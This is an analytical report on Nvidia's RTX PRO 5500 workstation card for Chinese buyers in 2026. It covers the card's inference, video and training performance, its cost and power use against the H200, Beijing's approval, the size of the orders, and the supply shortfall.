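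Nvidia has not published the card's AI speed. It is about 590 trillion 8-bit operations a second if Nvidia slowed the card to stay under the US export threshold, or about 840 trillion if the card runs as fast as the RTX 5090. GPUs reach only part of their top speed in real work. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RTX PRO 6000 reached 489 trillion operations a second, or 49 percent of its maximum, on a prompt of about 33,000 tokens. At half their top speeds, the RTX PRO 5500 would take 1.2 to 1.7 seconds to process the 8,000-token prompt, and an H200 would take about 0.5 seconds.

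Memory bandwidth makes almost no difference to those times. The 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, a common way to shrink models for inference. The workstation card can read all 16 GB in 0.01 seconds.

During decode, the GPU rereads the model's parameters for every new token, and for one user it does only two operations per parameter. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) estimates that this uses less than 0.2 percent of an H100's computing power. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, to about 87 tokens a second for one user of the 16 GB model on the RTX PRO 5500 (1,398 GB/s divided by 16 GB) and 300 on an H200.

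### Batches and the KV cache

Operators avoid wasting that computing power by processing many users' requests in one batch. The GPU reads each parameter once and uses it to compute the next token for everyone in the batch, so reading the parameters takes no longer for 60 users than for one.

Each user also has a KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model produces two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The GPU keeps them in memory because recalculating them for every new token would be very slow. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the cache for about 8,000 tokens takes up 2 GB in a 16-bit format or 1 GB in an 8-bit one, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

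Users can share the parameters but not their caches, and the GPU must read every user's cache at each step. The table shows the resulting speed limits for a 16 GB model when each user has a 1 GB cache.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | RTX PRO 5500, tokens per second (each user / total) | H200, tokens per second (each user / total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 GB | 82 / 82 | 282 / 282 |
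| 16 | 32 GB | 44 / 700 | 150 / 2,400 |
| 60 | 76 GB | 18 / 1,100 | 63 / 3,800 |
| 120 | 136 GB | does not fit | 35 / 4,200 |

Going from one user to 60 raises the workstation card's total output about thirteenfold. If each user's conversation were only 1,000 tokens long, the caches would be much smaller and the limit for 60 users would be about 3,500 tokens a second. The same card's limit can therefore differ threefold depending on how long the conversations are.

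Eighteen tokens a second is still faster than most people read, but a reasoning model might generate 5,000 hidden tokens before answering. The user would then wait more than four and a half minutes, compared with about 80 seconds on an H200 with the same batch. An operator could shorten the wait on the workstation card by putting fewer users in each batch, but would need more cards to serve the same number of users.

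AI agents need even more memory. Jiang and colleagues analyzed 4,265 sessions with coding agents, in which a typical step used about 119,000 tokens of earlier text. With Qwen3-32B in 8-bit format, the cache for that much text takes up about 15.5 GB, so an RTX PRO 5500 could hold only four such sessions alongside the model, while an H200 could hold eight. Newer models often have smaller caches for the same amount of text. DeepSeek's V3, for example, stores about 70 kilobytes per token in 16-bit form, roughly a quarter of what Qwen3-32B needs in the same format.

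### Measurements on similar cards

Jiang and colleagues ran the most useful tests, using three models on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition cards. Each card has 96 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,597 GB per second, according to Nvidia. The RTX PRO 5500 has one-eighth less of both, so its decode results should be roughly an eighth lower. One of the paper's four authors works for Tenstorrent, a chip company whose competing system the paper presents as better value. The team therefore had little reason to get the most out of Nvidia's cards, and a large internet company could probably get better results from them.

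*Silicon Showdown* (2026) tested the RTX 5090, and Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)* gives speeds for the RTX Pro 6000 Workstation Edition. Both cards have 28 percent more bandwidth than the RTX PRO 5500. The Pulsed Media page is an unsigned wiki, so its numbers deserve less weight.

| Model | GPUs | Bits per parameter | Users | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 8 | 37, with about 33,000 tokens each | about 630 |
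| Llama-3.3-70B | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 8 | 324, with about 8,000 tokens each | about 4,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 16 | 32, with about 16,000 tokens each | about 480 |
| Qwen3-8B | one RTX 5090 | 4 | 1 | 151 |
| Qwen3-8B | one RTX 5090 | 16 | 1 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | one RTX PRO 6000 | about 4 | 1 | 34 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | one RTX PRO 6000 | about 4 | 1 | 252 |

The totals in the top three rows follow from the bandwidth, cost and energy figures in Jiang and colleagues' paper. The server handled ten times as many users of the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit parameters as with 16-bit ones, though their conversations were half as long. Each user got about 14 tokens a second either way.

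These cards can get close to the limits set by their bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues measured 1,220 GB per second with one user, which is 76 percent of the tested card's rated bandwidth, and 1,480 GB per second with 37 users, which is 93 percent. At 76 percent of its own rated bandwidth, the RTX PRO 5500 would generate about 66 tokens a second for a single user of the 16 GB model, compared with 87 at full bandwidth.

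Small 4-bit models run further below the limit. The RTX 5090 reached over 80 percent of its limit with the 16-bit Qwen3-8B but only about a third with the 4-bit version. When the GPU needs only a few thousandths of a second to read the parameters, the time it takes to start each calculation matters more.

The last row shows the advantage of a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. It was seven times as fast as the 70-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory but comparatively little bandwidth for each user, which suits a card with 84 GB of fairly slow memory.

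Splitting a small model over several cards brought little benefit. Jiang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B on one, two, four and eight RTX PRO 6000s. Output per dollar was about the same on one, two or four cards, but 22 percent lower on eight, where exchanging data between cards took up half of each decode step. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), two RTX 5090s were only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast as one. If a model fits on one card, a company will usually do better to run a separate copy on each card.

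### Small and medium-sized models

The card's best use is therefore to run models of up to about 70 billion parameters, one copy per card. With this setup, the slow PCIe links hardly matter, and a company can add capacity one card at a time. Such models can translate, summarize, moderate comments, label videos and answer simpler chatbot questions.

The extra memory is a large advantage over the 32 GB RTX 5090. With the 16 GB model loaded, the RTX 5090 has room for at most 16 users with a 1 GB cache each, while the RTX PRO 5500 has room for more than 60. The RTX PRO 5500 has lower bandwidth, but it can run much larger batches, which matters more for a busy service.

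A model even slightly too big for one card runs much more slowly than one that fits. Pulsed Media also tried a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, on the RTX PRO 6000. The model took up roughly 105 GB, more than the card's 96 GB, and produced 2.7 tokens a second. The card's bandwidth would have allowed about 17 tokens a second if the model had fit.

None of the three companies publishes what share of its traffic goes to small models. ByteDance could be handling most of its 120 trillion daily tokens with models too large for one card.

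### Prefill for other machines

Large operators can run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, sending the KV cache between them over a network. This lets them use cheaper memory for prefill. Wei and colleagues found that an Nvidia A100 left about 97 percent of its memory bandwidth idle while processing prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

They then built a system in which four Tenstorrent cards with GDDR memory did the prefill and one A100 did the decode. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it answered 3.2 times as many requests within set time limits as the best alternative they tested. With a 4-billion-parameter model and short prompts, it answered only 24 requests a second, against 45.6 for a pair of A100s. The A100 processes short prompts so quickly that moving the work to slower cards brings no benefit.

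Chip companies are designing products for this division of labor. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia has announced, as a prefill chip that uses GDDR7 and works alongside GPUs with HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is also a prefill chip.

The card would pair well with the H20s that the three Chinese companies already own, which have nearly three times its memory bandwidth but only a third to a half of its 8-bit computing power. Running prefill on the new cards and decode on the H20s would use both chips better than running whole requests on either. Reports of the orders don't mention such a plan, but it would be a good reason to want the card.

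The network would not be a serious obstacle. The 1 GB cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes about a tenth of a second to cross a 100-gigabit link, and the prefill machine can send each layer's part of the cache while it computes the next layer.

*Cronus* (2025) points out that a slow prefill machine still makes users wait longer for the first word. The RTX PRO 5500 could reduce this delay by calculating with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed to between 1,190 and 1,680 trillion operations a second. The H200 can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, so its top speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Wei and colleagues argue that prefill tolerates low precision better than decode, in which small errors build up over a long answer.

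How much a company gains from separating the stages also depends on its traffic. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated eight models on rented GPUs with a fixed hourly budget. Separation helped all eight models when answers were 100 times as long as prompts, seven when prompts were 100 times as long as answers, and four when the lengths were equal. Coding agents may also need less prefill than their long histories suggest. In the sessions Jiang and colleagues studied, the typical step added only 875 tokens, and the rest was already cached.

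### Images, video and recommendations

Image and video generators start from random noise and refine it in a series of passes. Each pass processes the whole picture or clip, so the GPU uses every parameter many thousands of times after reading it once. Speed therefore depends mainly on computing power, as in prefill.

Alibaba's video model Wan 2.2 uses 14 billion of its 27 billion parameters in each pass. A five-second clip in 720p is about 75,000 tokens, so one pass takes at least 2,100 trillion operations, or about 3.5 seconds at 590 trillion a second. Reading the parameters for that pass in an 8-bit format takes 0.01 seconds. In a 16-bit format, all 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB, which fits on an RTX PRO 5500 but not on an RTX 5090.

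According to Nvidia, the April 2026 round of MLPerf, the AI industry's standard set of speed tests, includes Wan 2.2, but the results Nvidia has publicized are for its data-center systems. For the RTX PRO 5000 72GB, the closest workstation card below the 5500, Nvidia says image generation is 3.5 times as fast as on the previous generation and text generation twice as fast. These are the seller's own figures, but the larger gain in image generation is consistent with Nvidia having increased computing power faster than memory bandwidth.

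The RTX PRO 5500 also has video compression circuits, which the H200 lacks. A service such as ByteDance's Seedance has to compress every clip before sending it to the user, and the card can do that without occupying another processor. Video generation may be one of the best uses the three companies have for this card.

The card's suitability for recommendation systems is more mixed. These systems store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each video or product. The tables of embeddings can run to terabytes, so the card's 84 GB of memory is useful. But the GPU does little calculation with each entry it looks up, so the slow speed of that memory is a drawback.

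Newer recommendation systems add a model much like a language model, which processes a user's history in one pass without generating text, so its workload is closer to prefill. MLPerf now includes a test of such a model, DLRMv3. StorageReview reports that Nvidia combined the model with faster embedding lookups for this test. Search engines use similar one-pass models to turn documents into embeddings. These models are often small enough for many copies to run on one card.

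### The largest language models

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That would fill four RTX PRO 5500s and leave no room for a KV cache, so an operator would probably spread the model over all eight cards in a server.

One way to do this is to give each card an eighth of the model's layers. Each card runs its layers and then passes a small amount of data to the next, so PCIe is fast enough. But the cards work on each token one after another, so each user gets only the speed of a single card.

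Alternatively, all eight cards can work on each layer together. This is faster for the user, but the cards must combine their results about twice per layer, and they can't continue until each exchange is finished. DeepSeek's models have 61 layers, so each token requires roughly 122 exchanges.

Batching also takes away much of the benefit of a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek's models use 37 billion parameters per token, but different users' tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, a batch of 64 users would use about 87 percent of the experts in each layer, and the cards would have to read about 290 GB at every step.

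Eight RTX PRO 5500s working together could read that much in 0.026 seconds, which allows up to 39 tokens a second for each of 64 users, or about 2,500 in total. Both figures would halve if exchanging data between cards took half of each step, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' eight-card test with a much smaller model. If the layers were divided among the cards instead, the total could still reach 2,500 as long as the server processed eight batches at once, but each user would get only about 5 tokens a second, which is too slow for a reasoning model. Eight H200s could give each of 64 users up to 130 tokens a second, and they would lose much less time exchanging data because NVLink connects them.

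For long prompts, giving each card a different set of layers is better than splitting every layer across the cards. Passing an 8,000-token prompt through eight cards this way adds only about 0.013 seconds of PCIe traffic. Combining the cards' results in every layer would add almost 0.4 seconds, which is longer than the calculation itself takes. The card could therefore do prefill even for DeepSeek's models, with H20s or H200s doing the decode.

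NVIDIA reports that a server with eight H200s ran DeepSeek-R1 at 1,253 tokens a second per GPU with no limit on response time, and at 556 when responses had to be prompt. Based on its memory bandwidth, the RTX PRO 5500 would reach about 365 and 160. Slower links between GPUs would reduce those speeds, and 4-bit parameters would increase them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of slow links by reducing the connections between Tenstorrent's chips to the speed of an ordinary network. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters lost 50 to 67 percent of their speed, while an 8-billion-parameter model lost 24 to 33 percent. Larger models have more layers, so their chips must wait more often. PCIe is faster than the connections in that test, so the losses on Nvidia's cards should be smaller.

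Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fits the card better than DeepSeek's models. Its largest open version has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. At 4 bits it takes up about 199 GB, which leaves three cards with over 50 GB for caches. If the layers are divided among the cards, one user could get up to 164 tokens a second, nearly twice the limit for the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token. That advantage shrinks as more users join the batch.

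SemiAnalysis has tested this Qwen model on H200s using recorded coding-agent sessions. When each user received 102 tokens a second, an H200 handled about 8,400 tokens a second in total, at 4 cents per million. Most of those must be prompt tokens, many of them already cached, because about 13 users at that speed receive only 1,300 tokens a second in total. The comparison lists the RTX PRO 6000 but gives no results for it.

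Work with no deadline, such as labeling old videos or producing training data overnight, is easier because the operator can use very large batches and let each answer take minutes. *PipeMax* (2026) presents software for this kind of work and tests it on servers, including one with eight RTX 5090s and no NVLink. A company could move such jobs to workstation cards and keep its accelerators for users who are waiting.

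### Training

Training is the card's weakest use, and its disadvantage grows with the number of cards. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 GB of memory for training, and so at least 14 cards. A common method stores a slice of the model on each card, and the cards fetch the rest from each other when they need it. In each training step, a card receives the 140 GB of 16-bit parameters twice and sends out 140 GB of corrections to them. This takes about 6.6 seconds at full PCIe speed, compared with 0.9 seconds over the H200's NVLink.

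This delay is bearable with few cards. If each card processes 8,000 tokens per step, it calculates for about 23 seconds at half its top speed and can exchange most of the data during that time. But developers limit the total number of tokens in a step, because beyond a certain point extra tokens improve the model very little. If 50,000 cards share 60 million tokens per step, each card gets 1,200 tokens, finishes calculating in about 3.4 seconds, and would spend about half of every step waiting for data.

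Cards in different servers also have to communicate over a network that is often slower than PCIe. Engineers can reduce the traffic, but they are still at a large disadvantage to anyone with dedicated GPU links such as NVLink. Nvidia ran a training test with DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GPUs, in racks that each connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

Small models are much easier to train. Training a 3-billion-parameter model takes 48 GB, which fits on each card, and exchanging corrections takes about 0.2 seconds per step. This is consistent with The Information's report that ByteDance and others had trained small models on linked cards in early tests. NVIDIA also recommends the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000 for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model for a particular task. Fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added parameters, so it needs far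 less memory and traffic between cards than training from scratch.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning and its skill as an agent. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training system adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and it can take up most of the computing time because each attempt may run to thousands of tokens.

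Workstation cards can generate these attempts, leaving the accelerators free to update the model. The cards don't exchange data with each other and only need a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time. For a 32-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format, that copy is 32 GB and takes about three seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link.

The exception is only partial because a linked cluster still has to do the updates. If the workstation cards are too slow, the attempts come from an outdated version of the model and are less useful for training. If the model is too large for one card, generating attempts has the same problems as any other large-model decoding. Still, for a company short of accelerators, moving this work to workstation cards would free capacity for training.

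### Cost and power

It takes about 3.4 workstation cards to match one H200's memory bandwidth. The table compares the two at the prices reported for Chinese buyers.

| | One H200 | 3.4 RTX PRO 5500s |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $27,000 | about $39,000 |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | about 2,060 watts |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Memory | 141 GB | about 288 GB |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | about 2,040 to 2,880 |
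| Link speed per GPU, each direction | 450 GB/s | 64 GB/s |

The cards cost 45 percent more but have twice the memory and at least as much computing power. For prefill and video generation, the workstation card is roughly as good value as an H200, and better if the work can use 4-bit arithmetic. For decode with a small model, the H200 is cheaper, even at the $30,000 to $35,000 that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as its usual price. But hardly anyone in mainland China can buy one for that.

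Power is a clearer disadvantage. The RTX PRO 5500 draws up to 0.43 watts for each GB per second of bandwidth, nearly three times the H200's 0.15. Three million cards at full power would need 1,800 megawatts before cooling, while H200s with the same total bandwidth would need about 610 megawatts.

In practice the cards may draw less than their maximum power. Jiang and colleagues' results imply that each RTX PRO 6000 drew about 440 watts while generating text. Even at full power, using 3.4 cards instead of one H200 would add about $5,400 in electricity costs over three years at the paper's rate of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the price of the hardware, so power would deter these companies mainly if their data centers couldn't supply enough of it.

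The servers may cost more than the electricity. Jiang and colleagues price a complete server with eight RTX PRO 6000s at $28,137 per card, more than three times the cost of the card alone. Large companies pay much less than the retail prices behind that figure, but they would need 3.4 times as many slots as with H200s, plus the processors, network equipment and floor space to go with them. Three million cards would fill 375,000 eight-card servers.

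### Nvidia's software

The RTX PRO 5500 runs programs written for Nvidia's CUDA system, so the three companies can test a model on it with the same serving programs they use for their H20s. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* attributes GPUs' dominance in AI as much to this surrounding software as to the chips.

A shared system is especially useful when different chips handle different stages of a request. Wei and colleagues had to convert the KV cache between Tenstorrent's number format and Nvidia's, and rearrange the data, without slowing down either side. The system in *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) needed a compatibility module to divide work between GPUs from different makers. A company that used Huawei chips for prefill and H20s for decode would face a similar problem. Two Nvidia chips would require less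 conversion, though the formats that work best still differ between generations.

Engineers wrote many of the fastest CUDA routines specifically for the H100's generation, which includes the H20 and H200, using instructions that workstation Blackwell chips don't have. The companies would have to replace or rewrite these routines to get good speeds from the new card.

The benefit of the 4-bit format depends on the software. In *Silicon Showdown*, the RTX 5090 ran the 4-bit Qwen3-8B at 151 tokens a second with the newer version of Nvidia's inference software. With the older version it ran at 93, hardly faster than in 16 bits. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) tested a small Nvidia desktop computer with a related chip. For some 4-bit Qwen models, the software stored the parameters in 4 bits but calculated in a format with more bits. That saves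 memory and speeds up decode, but it gives up the faster arithmetic that would make the RTX PRO 5500 most attractive for prefill.

Adapting routines to the new card still takes much less work than moving a service to another company's chips, because engineers can get a model running first and then speed up the most important parts.

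## September to December 2026: approval in Beijing, the orders and the shortage

In September 2025, a Chinese regulator told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX 6000D. On 27 September 2026, about two weeks after Nvidia listed the RTX PRO 5500, The Information reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of the new cards they planned to buy. MIIT had also told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to the report, which cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). ByteDance was reportedly considering about one million cards.

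An intention to approve is weaker than a permit, and after conditionally approving H200 purchases in January, Beijing had let very few of the chips into the mainland. When Reuters asked about the MIIT report, an Nvidia spokesperson still blamed both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports". The company made much the same complaint to Bloomberg in November, though it may have been referring to the H200 both times.

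### Why Beijing might allow this card

Chinese officials do not appear to have explained the decision in public, so their reasons can only be inferred. The most likely reason is the shortage of computing power. Approving a card that companies want mainly for inference goes against the officials' July guidance to prioritize Chinese processors for that work, so MIIT has presumably accepted that Huawei, Cambricon and the other Chinese chipmakers cannot soon meet the demand for inference chips.

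The approval may also do less harm to Chinese chipmakers than the size of the orders suggests. Three million RTX PRO 5500s have as much memory bandwidth as 2.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips, about three and a half times Huawei's reported production plan for 2026. If Nvidia delivers only 300,000 cards, they would match the bandwidth of about 260,000 of Huawei's chips, and Huawei could still expect to sell everything it makes. It is unclear whether officials knew in September how few cards Nvidia could supply. They may have asked for purchase plans partly to gauge demand.

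The card may also appeal because it can go straight to China, without the user screening and US testing required for the H200, if its computing power is under the US threshold. Officials who worried in 2025 about location tracking and hidden controls in Nvidia's chips might prefer that, but Nvidia designs both products, so the security argument is not very strong.

MIIT also keeps some control by collecting purchase plans. It can approve less than a company asks for, approve only certain uses, or stop approving purchases when Chinese chips become easier to get.

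### From three million cards to ten million

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent accounted for about half of the Chinese orders that Reuters described on 20 October. Two of its sources said that customers in China had ordered more than six million cards, BNN Bloomberg reports. At $11,400 each, six million cards would cost about $68 billion. On 2 December, The Information reported orders for more than ten million cards; ten million would cost $114 billion at that price. That is more than twice what the three companies together spend on buildings and equipment in a year, though the total includes orders from many other buyers.

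These totals may count some demand twice. Companies often buy Nvidia hardware through distributors and server makers, and a buyer worried about supply can ask several of them for the same cards. Some smaller buyers also plan to rent out computing power, and their customers may include the large internet companies that have placed their own orders.

The best-documented order is a contract for 20,000 cards signed by Tansun Technology (天阳科技), a Shenzhen-listed company that mainly sells software and consulting to banks. Kwon cites the contract as confirmation that Chinese companies have signed actual purchase contracts. It covers only about 0.3 percent of the six million cards, but Tansun had to publish some of the terms.

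### Tansun's contract

Tansun announced the purchase on its WeChat account on the morning of 9 October, and its share price closed 12.38 percent higher that day. The post did not mention the price, the seller, the delivery schedule or what the cards were for. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange later sent the company a regulatory letter saying that the information was inaccurate and incomplete and that the company had not adequately warned investors of the risks, according to 金融界's *天阳科技及董秘收深交所监管函，GPU采购信披不准确不完整* (2026). 东方财富网's *天阳科技蹭“英伟达”热点 收到交易所监管函* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal, describes the post as an attempt to profit from the excitement about Nvidia.

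On 13 October Tansun published a formal filing, 天阳科技's *关于签订日常经营合同的公告* (2026). It identifies the seller only as "Company X", citing commercial secrecy. It lists inference first among the uses, followed by professional graphics, engineering simulation, and audio and video processing. It warns that deliveries may be late or short because of chip supply and foreign technology controls.

The filing also does not give the price. 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026) found one Chinese online shop taking advance orders for the card at 89,999 yuan (almost $13,000), and estimated from the prices of similar cards that Tansun would pay 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan. At the $11,400 per card reported for the large internet companies, 20,000 cards would cost $228 million, or about 1.6 billion yuan. Tansun had only about 508 million yuan in cash at the end of June, according to 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应*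 (2026).

Tansun plans to cover the gap with bank credit and leasing, and expects to reuse its money because the cards will arrive in batches. It has also been moving into computing rental, and in May it agreed to finance 3.5 to 4 billion yuan of equipment for another company's rental business. 第一财经 reports that Tansun aims to serve large internet companies and AI developers, but the filing names customers in media, health care and education for the new cards. Tansun could be buying for any of these groups, so its order does not show how much computing its existing customers need.

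### How many cards will arrive

Published estimates of supply range from a few tens of thousands of cards to three million. They are mostly consistent, because they cover different periods and different groups of customers.

One source in the Reuters story said Nvidia could make no more than three million RTX PRO 5500s for the whole world in 2027. Another said Nvidia had told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. Tom's Hardware quotes a Bloomberg story of 4 November as saying that buyers would receive "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of their orders over the next few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), which also summarises the Bloomberg story, gives the period as four months and adds that one of the main buyers expects total deliveries to reach 700,000 by the end of 2027.

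| Estimate | Who would get the cards | Period | Number of cards | Share of six million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production limit | Customers worldwide | 2027 | up to 3 million | up to 50%, if all went to China |
| 5 to 10 percent of requests | Chinese customers | Not stated | 300,000 to 600,000 | 5 to 10% |
| One buyer's projection | Apparently all Chinese customers | To the end of 2027 | 700,000 | about 12% |
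| Roughly 1 percent of orders | Chinese customers | November 2026 to early March 2027 | about 60,000 | 1% |

The figures in the second row depend on the assumption that the warning to partners applies evenly to all six million cards. For the three large companies alone, 5 to 10 percent would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion instead of the $35 billion in the headlines.

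The 1 percent figure is low mainly because it covers the first few months. Radar Digital reports that Bloomberg's sources expected thousands of cards by December and tens of thousands in February. This matches Nvidia's schedule, with samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter. If about 60,000 cards arrive by early March, deliveries must average 64,000 a month after that to reach 700,000 by the end of the year. That is more than four times the average for the first four months, which is a steep but normal increase for a new product.

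The buyer's projection of 700,000 cards probably covers all Chinese customers, because Radar Digital compares it with the six million cards they ordered in total. If the buyer was instead predicting only its own deliveries, China as a whole would get far more, and the projection would conflict with the warning of 5 to 10 percent.

The limit of three million is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. If Nvidia made that many cards and sent 700,000 to China, 2.3 million would be left for the rest of the world. Customers elsewhere are unlikely to want so many because they can buy the stronger RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia probably either plans to make far fewer than three million or has given its Chinese customers a cautious estimate and could send them more later. The two numbers came from different people and may reflect different stages of Nvidia's planning.

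New orders also lower the percentages without changing the number of cards. 60,000 cards are 0.6 percent of the ten million in The Information's December report, and 700,000 are 7 percent. The number of cards is more useful than the percentage for judging how much computing power Chinese companies will gain.

### Why Nvidia can't make more

Stan reports that two of Reuters' sources expect Nvidia, from 2027, to give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next platform for large data centers. TSMC declined to comment. Nvidia has more customers for its data-center systems than it can supply, and it earns more from those systems than from workstation cards.

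Three million cards would need fairly little silicon by TSMC's standards. Factories make chips in batches on round silicon wafers, and a standard wafer has room for about 70 of the card's GB202 processors. The order would therefore take at least 43,000 wafers, while TSMC shipped the equivalent of about 13 million in 2024. Only some of TSMC's factories can make a chip this advanced, and other companies have booked much of their output. Still, Nvidia's priorities seem to limit the supply of cards more than TSMC's physical capacity does.

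TSMC makes Rubin's GPUs with a newer process than it uses for the GB202, so a factory can't switch quickly between the two. But TSMC has been converting some of its older lines to the newer process, which leaves less capacity for chips like the GB202. Moving capacity back would take time, and a wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory before packaging and testing. Until the spring of 2027, Nvidia could therefore do little about orders placed in September and October.

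The RTX PRO 5500 also competes with the RTX 5090 gaming card for the same GB202 chips. Nvidia earns more by putting them in the workstation card but would be reluctant to abandon its best-known gaming product.

Memory may be another bottleneck. Three million cards with 28 GDDR7 chips each would use 84 million chips. The companies that make GDDR7 (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) also make the scarce HBM used in AI accelerators.

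Nvidia may be short of parts for gaming cards too. In late November, users of a Chinese forum for graphics-card distributors claimed that the companies that build Nvidia's gaming cards would get 20 to 30 percent fewer RTX 50-series products, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*. Most cards in that series use smaller processors than the GB202, but nearly all use GDDR7. If the cut affects the whole series, a memory shortage would explain it better than a decision to save GB202 chips for workstation cards. But forum posts are weak evidence, and none of Reuters' sources is reported to have blamed memory for the shortage of RTX PRO 5500s.

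Nvidia may also be wary of making millions of cards for China. Decisions in Washington and Beijing have already left it with unsold H20s and H200s, and either government could stop sales of the RTX PRO 5500 just as quickly. Nvidia could sell unwanted cards elsewhere more easily than the China-only H20, but probably not by the million or for $11,400 each.

### Ordering more than they need

Buyers have a reason to order more than they need during a shortage. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to get 10 percent of its order will ask for a million, ten times its real need.

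Suppose ten companies each need 100,000 cards, and Nvidia has 300,000 to share out in proportion to orders. If all ten order what they need, each gets 30,000. If one of them orders 300,000 instead, it gets 75,000 and the others get 25,000 each. The others then have an incentive to do the same. Once all ten have tripled their orders, each is back to 30,000 cards, but total orders have risen from one million to three million and Nvidia can fill only 10 percent of them. A company that went back to ordering the 100,000 it needs would now get fewer than 11,000.

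Supply-chain researchers Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this behavior "shortage gaming" in 1997. The supplier risks building factories or stock for demand that disappears once the shortage ends. Cisco, a US maker of network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of stock in 2001, partly because customers had placed duplicate orders during a shortage and then stopped buying.

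The timing of the Chinese orders fits this pattern. They grew from six million to more than ten million cards in the six weeks after Reuters reported that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. But the November US rule on data centers abroad also gave the companies a real reason to want more cards in China. Nobody has published direct evidence that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent inflated their orders.

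Their real needs could also be very large. ByteDance's traffic in March 2026 could already have occupied roughly 700,000 cards, so the company may want most of the one million it was reportedly considering. Tencent and Alibaba publish less about their traffic, so their needs are harder to judge.

The companies might have exaggerated their demand to MIIT as well as to Nvidia. Beijing had approved far fewer H200s than they wanted, so a company that expected the same again had reason to report a high figure. It would then have needed to place an order of similar size to make its plan look credible.

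Exaggerating an order works only if the supplier divides its products in proportion to orders, and Nvidia may not. Jensen Huang told investors in 2024 that the company tried to avoid sending chips to customers whose data centers weren't ready for them. Nvidia could also favor customers who pay early or have bought a lot before. If ByteDance and its rivals expected Nvidia to weigh such things, they had less to gain from a very large order.

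### Whether deposits would stop them

A large non-refundable deposit would make it expensive for buyers to exaggerate their orders. A 10 percent deposit on a million cards, for example, would be $1.14 billion. The terms the three companies have agreed to are not public, so it is unclear whether they have paid anything yet.

Tansun's contract is the best available guide to what such terms might look like, though a company its size has much less bargaining power than ByteDance. Tansun makes an advance payment of an undisclosed amount. It then pays for each batch in full after inspecting the cards and before the seller ships them. The advance payment counts toward the last batch.

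If Nvidia fails to supply the cards, the seller returns Tansun's money and owes no compensation. The seller is also not liable for delays that Nvidia causes. If Nvidia never filled the order, Tansun would therefore lose only the use of its advance payment until the refund.

Tansun takes more risk if the cards arrive. It must pay a penalty if it refuses them. If it pays more than 30 days late, the seller can cancel the contract and keep the advance payment. Tansun has about 508 million yuan in cash and would struggle to pay for all 20,000 cards at once. If Nvidia filled only 10 percent of the order, Tansun would need about 160 million yuan for 2,000 cards. Terms like these don't discourage a buyer from ordering more cards than it needs if it is confident that most of them won't come.

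Nvidia has not wanted to appear stricter than this. In January 2026 Reuters reported that it was asking Chinese customers to pay in full and in advance for H200s, with no right to cancel. Nvidia denied requiring advance payment and said it would never make customers pay for products they did not receive.

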